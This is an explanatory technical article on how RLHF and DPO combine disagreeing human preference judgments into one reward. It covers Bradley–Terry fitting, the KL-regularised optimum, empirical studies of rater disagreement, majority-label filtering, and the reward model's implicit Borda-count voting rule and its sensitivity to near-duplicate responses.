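# Aggregating disagreeing human preferences in RLHF and DPO

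## How preference training turns many judgments into one score

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers adjust the model towards responses that people judge to be better. It follows pretraining, during which the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, during which it learns to imitate example answers. People called raters read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers collect these comparisons instead of rules because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. Developers then use thousands of comparisons from many raters to produce a single numerical score for each response, and train the model further towards responses that score highly. The score estimates the raters' standard if they share one, but if their standards differ, it also reflects how much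 weight the training formulas implicitly give to each.

The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF trains a separate scoring model on the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which reaches the same goal without the separate scoring model.

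### From comparisons to a reward model

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the data yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater chooses response a over response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

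P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between two responses' scores gives a 50% chance that the first is preferred, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can determine only the gaps between scores.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number in place of a next-word prediction. Its training minimises the logistic loss, which for a comparison with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is

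−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The training step changes the two scores more in the second case. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons in this way gives a pooled reward.

### The KL penalty

The second half of RLHF trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Write π₀ for the policy at the start and π for the policy in training. The objective is to maximise

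average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it has seen, and a policy without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight β sets the price of moving away. (Letters vary between papers, and some authors write β for the reciprocal of this weight.)

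In practice a reinforcement-learning algorithm climbs towards the maximum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy. On paper the maximum has a closed form. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one average of r − β log(π / π₀). Some rearrangement turns this into −β · KL(π ‖ π†) plus a quantity that does not depend on π, where

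π†(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, there to make the probabilities add to one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best available choice is π = π†. The trained model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β.

When β is small, this formula turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other at β = 1, 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.02. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a flaw in how the score combines people's judgments can look minor in the reward model and become large in the policy.

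### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues read the closed form backwards. If π† is the best policy for some reward, then that reward is

r(x, y) = β log(π†(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The obstacle is Z(x), because nobody can sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x), which is the same for both, cancels. Putting the expression into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

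−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The DPO loss is computed from probabilities that language models output directly, so ordinary supervised training can minimise it on a fixed set of comparisons. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

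RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the policy is flexible enough to represent it and the comparisons are plentiful. DPO therefore handles disagreement the same way RLHF does. It still gives each response a score, but the score is implicit in the policy. It is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised that response's probability.

### Preference training in 2026

Both routes remain in use, though language models now supply many of the judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, ends with reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model and collects no new human labels. This stage comes last and is kept short because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and a short stage gives the policy less time to do so. The recipe uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO so that the reward applies to the policy's current responses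 instead of a fixed dataset.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes offline and online forms of DPO. For the offline form, the developers discarded the human or machine labels that came with a public dataset, generated new responses with 24 models, and had a large language model score each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the four scores and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The online form samples new responses from the policy at every step and has a judge model score them. On the smaller Apertus model, offline DPO barely changed the score on a test of instruction following (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. The two runs used different judges, so the gap is not due to fresh sampling alone, but it suggests that methods with the same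 optimum in theory can give different results in practice. The online runs set β at 0.1. The offline run set it at 25 in a variant that divides by response length, which is equivalent to 0.1 for a response of 250 tokens (word fragments).

The open OLMo 3 models are trained similarly. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), their DPO stage uses 125,000 pairs based on a rule of thumb about which of two models is stronger and another 125,000 from a GPT judge. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers follows. Developers can also score responses against a written list of criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that these scores are easily converted into comparisons for DPO.

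Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training material. Using a judge model doesn't remove the problem of combining views, because the judge still gives each response a single score. Where people would disagree about that score, the outcome depends on the rubric and the judge's training.

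### Where the rater drops out

The loss functions above don't take the rater's identity as an input. Each training record consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If two raters disagree about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, their records have the responses swapped, and the reward model has to fit both records with one pair of scores.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company asks customers to judge the responses of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all the customers' choices together makes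 the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. The raters' incomes would explain the disagreement, but the reward model never receives that information. Siththaranjan et al. also point out that hidden context need not be a difference between people. In one widely used public dataset, raters were instructed to favour helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others, and the combined data do not separate the two.

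Raters' choices can conflict because of random error or systematic disagreement. Sources of random error include fatigue, mood and the examples a rater has just seen, according to *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook. Systematic disagreement is a difference between raters that would persist if each were asked again. Standard training treats all conflict as random error. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of a common truth. Many developers also replace a split among raters with the majority's choice before training begins.

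Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose response a over response b. Every rater might slightly prefer a and choose it six times in ten, or 60 raters might always choose a and 40 always choose b. In both cases, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair scores a 0.41 higher than b. Asking each rater a second time would distinguish the cases, because raters would repeat their answer only 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Preference datasets seldom allow this check. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor because of cost, although their raters agreed only about 73% of the time. They acknowledged that multiple labels per comparison would help to locate disagreement, and that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

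The distinction matters because more data cures only one of the two problems. With random error of the Bradley–Terry kind, the estimated scores settle on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. With systematic disagreement they settle on a precise description of nobody in particular. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, allow for both at once. In their model each person i has a utility uᵢ(y) for every response, a number for how good it is for that person, and chooses a over b with probability

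σ( η · (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)) )

Here η is the choice sharpness. When it is high, people nearly always pick the response with the higher utility for them, so any remaining conflict in the data comes from differences between people's utilities. The usual pipeline fits one reward to the whole population's choices and so serves a "mythical user", in the paper's phrase.

### Three responses and two groups

In a small example of this conflict, a population consists of two groups, with a share w of 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. Everyone in a group has the same utilities for three possible responses to one prompt, given as ratings out of 10.

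| Response | Group 1 (w = 0.6) | Group 2 (w = 0.4) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.2 |

Maximising the mean picks A, which group 2 rates 1. The runner-up, B, costs only 0.2 points of mean rating and leaves nobody below 5. (The means also presuppose that a 10 from one group is worth as much as a 10 from the other.)

With the mean rating as the reward and a starting policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the closed form yields the following.

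| Policy | A | B | C | Group 1's average rating | Group 2's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| β = 1 | 47% | 39% | 14% | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% | 9.4 | 1.8 |

Going from the starting policy to β = 0.1 raises the population's mean rating from 5.9 to 6.4 but lowers group 2's rating by 3.5 points. With a choice sharpness of 1 on this scale, members of group 1 choose A over B more than 99% of the time and members of group 2 choose B over A more than 99% of the time, so almost all of the disagreement over that pair is systematic rather than the result of error.

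The choice of A, however, depends on having the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by least squares recovers the mean. But training usually uses comparisons, and a member of group 1 who picks A over B produces the same record whether they rated the two responses 10 and 5 or 6 and 5. A reward model trained on such records recovers the order of the responses' Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that it beats another response from the pool, and the order of these scores may not match the order of the means.

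## How much raters disagree, and what a pooled reward model makes of it

In the example above, group 1 ranks A over B over C, and group 2 ranks B over C over A. Most preference datasets can't show whether real raters are divided like this, because only one person judged each comparison. In the few datasets with several judgments per comparison, raters often disagree, but it is harder to establish how much of the disagreement is systematic.

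### How often raters disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose developers had previously published only one combined label per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four raters who called one response slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers called a comparison contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, some raters found one response significantly better while others found the other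 significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of contested comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories. One comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
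| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row looks much like rater error, since one rater can miss a mistake that another catches. Most of the other causes are matters of taste or need, and few are moral or political. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so its raters had many more refusals to disagree about.

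However, the table doesn't prove that most of the disagreement is systematic. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and two readers agreed only moderately on the categories. A difference in length may explain why two people chose differently, but the same person might also choose the long answer one day and the short one the next.

### How a reward model scores a contested comparison

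A reward model that reflected its raters would score two responses far apart when people agree on the better one and close together when they are split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict the 1-to-5 score, treated sharp splits much more like agreement than like ties. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they were sharply split, and 0.86 when most raters had declared a tie.

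The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap between two responses could signal that raters disagree. They measured how often a contested comparison had a smaller gap than an uncontested one. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard reward models scored 44% to 49%. Training on every rater's label instead of the combined one didn't make the gaps better at identifying contested comparisons, though on MultiPref it lowered the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model gave the response it scored higher from 0.79 to 0.67 on comparisons where raters agreed.

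Part of the reason is that one score per response can't represent every pattern of votes. Suppose everyone in the three-response example always picks the response they rate higher. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C. To fit those two results in the Bradley–Terry model, A's score must be 0.41 above both B's and C's, which makes B and C equal. But everyone prefers B to C, so no set of three scores fits all three results, and training can only produce a compromise.

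Reward models that predict a spread of ratings as well as an average can recover some of the missing information from the text. They reached 58% to 65% on the warning test, and the best of them predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard models. Language models used as judges had the same problem as standard reward models. On MultiPref, a judge model picked a winner in 74% of contested comparisons and 73% of those where raters agreed.

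### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two raters give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of machine-generated research ideas, two human raters avoided opposite choices 90% of the time but gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time.

Raters also agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

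κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, in a version that penalises large differences more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement relative to chance, and it can handle a varying number of raters.

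These measures don't distinguish conflicting standards from random error. In the three-response example, if everyone always picks the response they rate higher, two random people agree 52% of the time on A against B, 52% on A against C and 100% on B against C. The average is 68%, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if chance agreement is 50%. In a second population, everyone has the same standard but picks the better response only 80% of the time. Two of these people also agree 68% of the time, so kappa is again 0.36. Adding a third rater doesn't distinguish the two populations either, because three raters are unanimous on 52% of comparisons in both.

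A hundred raters per comparison would reveal how the votes split, but not why. Researchers can look for the reason by asking the same people again or by following each person across several comparisons. In the divided population, the same 60% choose A over both B and C. If independent errors produced both 60–40 votes, only 36% would choose A both times.

Few datasets allow either check. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), available datasets don't reliably include rater identities and usually lack any record of a rater's condition or of what the rater had seen before. In a small repeat test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same responses again after three days and preferred the same one as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. If that rate were typical, the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's raters could arise even if they all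 had the same standards.

With numerical ratings, researchers can divide up the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = variance between groups + variance between people in the same group + variance in one person's repeated ratings

In the example, response A's ratings have a variance of 19.4 and those of B and C only 2.2 each, so A is the divisive response. All of this variance lies between the groups, because everyone within a group gives a response the same rating. In real data, estimating the first term requires knowing who belongs to which group, and separating the other two requires repeated ratings.

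In a Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that choosing a single winning response discards others that raters also find acceptable. They asked 20 people to mark responses as acceptable or not, with only three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. The researchers attribute this to different but valid cultural and historical viewpoints. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be defended as the year of Malaysia's independence, depending on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later. But the 79% figure is not evidence of distinct viewpoints, because the participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved responses.

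### Differences between groups and individuals

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four models' responses on a slider scored from 1 to 100. Beforehand, they also rated how much different qualities matter in a language model. They broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

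In PRISM, the ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven places among those from Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the four offered. These differences are hard to attribute to values alone, because people also chose different topics. But ratings still differed from person to person within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as those asking whether God exists. Length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variance in scores. They may have mattered less than in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 because PRISM's models were instructed to keep their responses under about 50 words, which left less room for differences in length and format.

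A larger study found that preferences varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK across 22 demographic groups. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models, then picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in the UK it dropped from second to tenth. However, many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so small changes in opinion could move them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear overall winner, with a 95.6% estimated probability of being the best model for the combined population.

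In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 participants in the US and Germany rated 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, with about three people rating each response. Ratings differed in 85% of cases, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Women found the responses more toxic than men did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did. But only seven of the 20 combinations of a quality with gender, age, politics or ethnicity showed a significant effect. Within single groups, such as women or conservatives, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was only 0.33 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement remained after people were sorted by a demographic label.

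Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, after surveying 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, some of which leaned towards opposing values, such as tradition and secular reasoning. Within every country, people differed widely in their average choices. Some of this spread must be random error, because each person's position on each scale of values rests on only about seven prompts.

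The same researchers found that ordinary preference data may hide disagreement about values because the candidate responses are too similar. When they drew four responses from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%. If the responses in older datasets were as similar as the usual ones, raters had little to disagree about except style. Training a model to favour a given value barely worked with the usual responses, even when every label favoured that value. With the more varied responses, the trained model beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The team then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts,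 and the median participant made 67 comparisons, so researchers can follow individuals across many choices.

A summary can also be uninformative even when the groups are known. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that reverses the two percentages still predicts the overall 50% perfectly. Finer groups can expose such errors, but each contains fewer people, so its estimates are less certain.

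### The case that much of it is noise or ambiguity

Raters sometimes agree almost completely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. A single reward loses very little on tasks like this, and Halpern and colleagues note that pooled training has worked well in practice where raters largely agree.

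Some recorded preferences may not be preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the scores differed by at least that much in 36% of similar pairs. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to the same request in different words.

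The researchers classified 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies that involved identical text. They judged that in 57% the rater had no real opinion, usually because the content gave no basis for one, and that in 32% the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. These percentages apply only to the inconsistencies. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but their evidence weakens the assumption that conflicting ratings reflect conflicting values.

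Raters also disagree when instructions are unclear. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same answer every time, so anyone relying on a repeat test would wrongly conclude that the raters have different values when they are answering different questions. A clearer question would resolve this without a new aggregation method. Similarly, about a fifth of the contested comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 involve prompts with several reasonable readings, where the model could ask the user what they meant.

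Raters disagree about a substantial minority of comparisons. Plausible differences in taste or need lie behind most of the cases that researchers have examined, but the evidence doesn't show that every split vote reflects a clash of values. Demographic labels predict some of the disagreement but leave most of it unexplained. The share due to random error remains unknown, because few datasets include repeat judgments of the same comparison by the same person.

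### Majority labels and filtered data

Many developers train on majority labels, which make a 2–1 vote look the same as a 3–0 vote. Halpern and colleagues observe that using these labels amounts to a different voting rule. The labels also exaggerate the majority's lead. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three random raters will favour A 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so 85% of the time. The score gap that best fits the labels grows from 0.41 with individual votes to 0.61 with three raters and 1.7 with 25. If developers keep only the majority label, hiring more raters per comparison makes the minority less visible.

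Discarding contested comparisons goes further. Suppose three raters judge each comparison and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. In the three-response example, the developer keeps every comparison of B with C but only 28% of those of A with B. A wins 77% of the remaining comparisons with B, up from 60%, which triples the fitted gap between them to 1.22. In general, keeping only comparisons on which all n raters agree multiplies a Bradley–Terry gap by n, which affects the trained policy in the same way as dividing β by n. The filter strengthens a correct signal if everyone has the same standard and makes occasional mistakes, but if the population is divided, it removes most of the evidence of the division and inflates the larger group's lead in what remains.

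Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out comparisons with high disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons where raters had called one response "much better", because their "slightly better" verdicts were less consistent. This makes the test more reliable but also easier.

Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement by using each to train seven models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response by 0.229, and taking the majority's rating by 0.158. Using only responses on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, but that result is hard to interpret because only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings, which left the models far less to learn from. The difference between averaging and majority voting is more informative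 because both produce one label per response, but an average preserves some of the dissent that a majority label discards. However, lower toxicity doesn't show that the models served dissenting raters better.

Developers can also remove inconsistent raters instead of contested comparisons, but this too can change the result. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't rely on them to screen for reliable raters in advance. The researchers left open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would perform better.

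## The voting rule inside reward models and DPO

When raters disagree, a reward model still ranks the responses. Under ideal conditions, its ranking matches that of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter places below it. A candidate's Borda score is the share of possible points it earns. The match results from the logistic loss, though developers of language models didn't set out to use this rule.

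### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with m candidate responses. Raters compare every pair equally often, and there are enough comparisons to reveal P(a, b), the exact share of raters who choose a over b. The reward model is unrestricted, meaning that it can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others. Training then minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses

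The first step is to find where the slope of this loss is zero. Changing r(a) affects only the terms that involve a. For each rival b, those terms contribute σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b) to the slope, which is the predicted win rate of a over b minus the observed one. At the minimum these differences sum to zero:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a, b), summed over every b other than a

Dividing both sides by m − 1 gives the second step. For every response, the average predicted win rate equals the average observed win rate, which is the Borda score. The predictions for single pairs can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out for each response.

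For the last step, add ½ to both sides, as if a had also drawn with itself. The left side becomes F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all m responses c. F is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t. Since

F(r(a)) = ½ + (m − 1) · Borda(a)

a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

The loss sometimes has no minimum, for example when one response wins every comparison and its score can grow without limit. Theorists then add a small penalty on squared scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty adds a positive multiple of r(a) to the predicted side of the equation. That term also increases with the score, so the responses are still ranked in Borda order.

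Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Several authors rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry, and a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda rankings in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and extended it to any hidden context, including differences between raters.

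In the three-response example, where everyone always picks the response they rate higher, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by 18 percentage points, and the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. But the predicted average win rates match the actual ones exactly, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

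DPO minimises the same loss, with β log(π / π₀) in place of the score. If the policy is flexible enough, the factor by which DPO multiplies a response's probability therefore also follows the Borda order. The final probabilities may not, because the response with the highest Borda score can still be rare after training if it was very rare at the start.

Real training departs from these conditions. Many responses appear in only one comparison, and some developers pair a strong response with a weak one. If responses are compared against different alternatives, each predicted average still matches the observed one, but the averages are no longer comparable with each other, much like win rates from different sports leagues. The theorem describes what the method tends towards with balanced data and a flexible model.

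### When the Borda order matches the mean rating

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda order with the order of mean utilities. Each person's utility for a response is the population mean plus a personal deviation. The two orders agree if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, provided that near-ties are possible. Of any two responses, the one with the higher mean then has the same distribution of utilities as the other, but shifted upwards. It therefore beats any third response at least as often as the other does, and it wins most direct comparisons between the two.

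Random error can satisfy this condition, but systematic disagreement often violates it because some responses divide people more than others, as A does in the three-response example.

Suppose that when the college-aid chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, 80% of users lose 1 point of utility and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises mean utility by 3.2 points, but responses that mention it lose four out of five comparisons, so the reward model gives them lower scores.

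The Borda order can differ from the order by mean utility even when a majority prefers the response with the higher mean in every pair. In an example from the same paper, response a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has utility 2 for everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities rank the three in that order. But a wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival, while b wins 40% against a and 90% against c, for an average win rate of 65%. The fitted reward therefore ranks b first, although b's mean utility is less than half of a's.

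Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference with an identity. The Borda score of a response is its average percentile, where each person's percentile records how the response ranks among all the candidates for that person. Moving from the middle of someone's ranking to the top counts the same whether it adds half a point of utility or fifty. If most candidates are of middling quality, the Borda score gives less weight to very high and very low utilities than the mean does. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which the paper warns could be dangerous to cater to. (No method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone.)

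### How the other candidates change the winner

If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60 to 40. Adding C, which nobody prefers to B, reverses the result.

| Response | Borda score, A and B only | Borda score with C | Policy at β = 0.1, A and B only | Policy at β = 0.1 with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 98% | 5% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2% | 95% |
| C | – | 0.2 | – | under 0.01% |

Both policies start with equal probabilities for the candidates. No rater has changed their mind about A and B. B gains because it wins every comparison with C, while A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a voting rule should rank two options using only people's preferences between those two, and the Borda count violates this condition.

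The violation has a reasonable defence. Group 2 ranks C between B and A, which suggests that it strongly prefers B to A, while group 1 ranks nothing between A and B. The Borda count uses these positions as a rough measure of intensity, and here the measure is correct, since the two responses are 7 points apart for group 2 and 5 points apart for group 1. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower majority support, and as marking down polarising ones. B fits this description because it is the compromise between the two groups. They also report the classic objection that such a rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

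However, this defence depends on the pool of candidates. Positions measure intensity well if the candidates are spread evenly over the range of quality, but the usual pipeline doesn't ensure this. If group 1 rated B at 1 and C at 0, all the comparisons would be the same and B would still win, even though most people would then consider B a terrible answer.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, so a pool may contain several versions of one answer and only one of another. Suppose raters are indifferent between versions of the same answer and split evenly when comparing them.

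| Pool | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Four versions of A, one B, one C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
| One A, four versions of B, one C | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| One A, one B, four versions of C | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |

Extra versions of either A or B help A, because B loses to each version of A, and versions of B only tie with one another. So the winner depends on how many paraphrases the sampling happened to produce, a number that doesn't reflect what people want.

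Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones and have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to them. Procaccia and colleagues adapted the idea to reward models, calling a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the existing scores and gives the two similar responses nearly the same score. The standard fit fails this test. In their counterexample, three groups of raters rank responses a, b and c in a cycle, and a has the highest total win rate (1.59, against 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c). Duplicating c makes b the winner, with 2.14 to 2.04 for a, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time.

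Their remedy is to give each response a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Training multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. For example, if the space is a unit square, candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, close to the original's 0.375. The other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda count in which a group of paraphrases has about as much influence as a single response.

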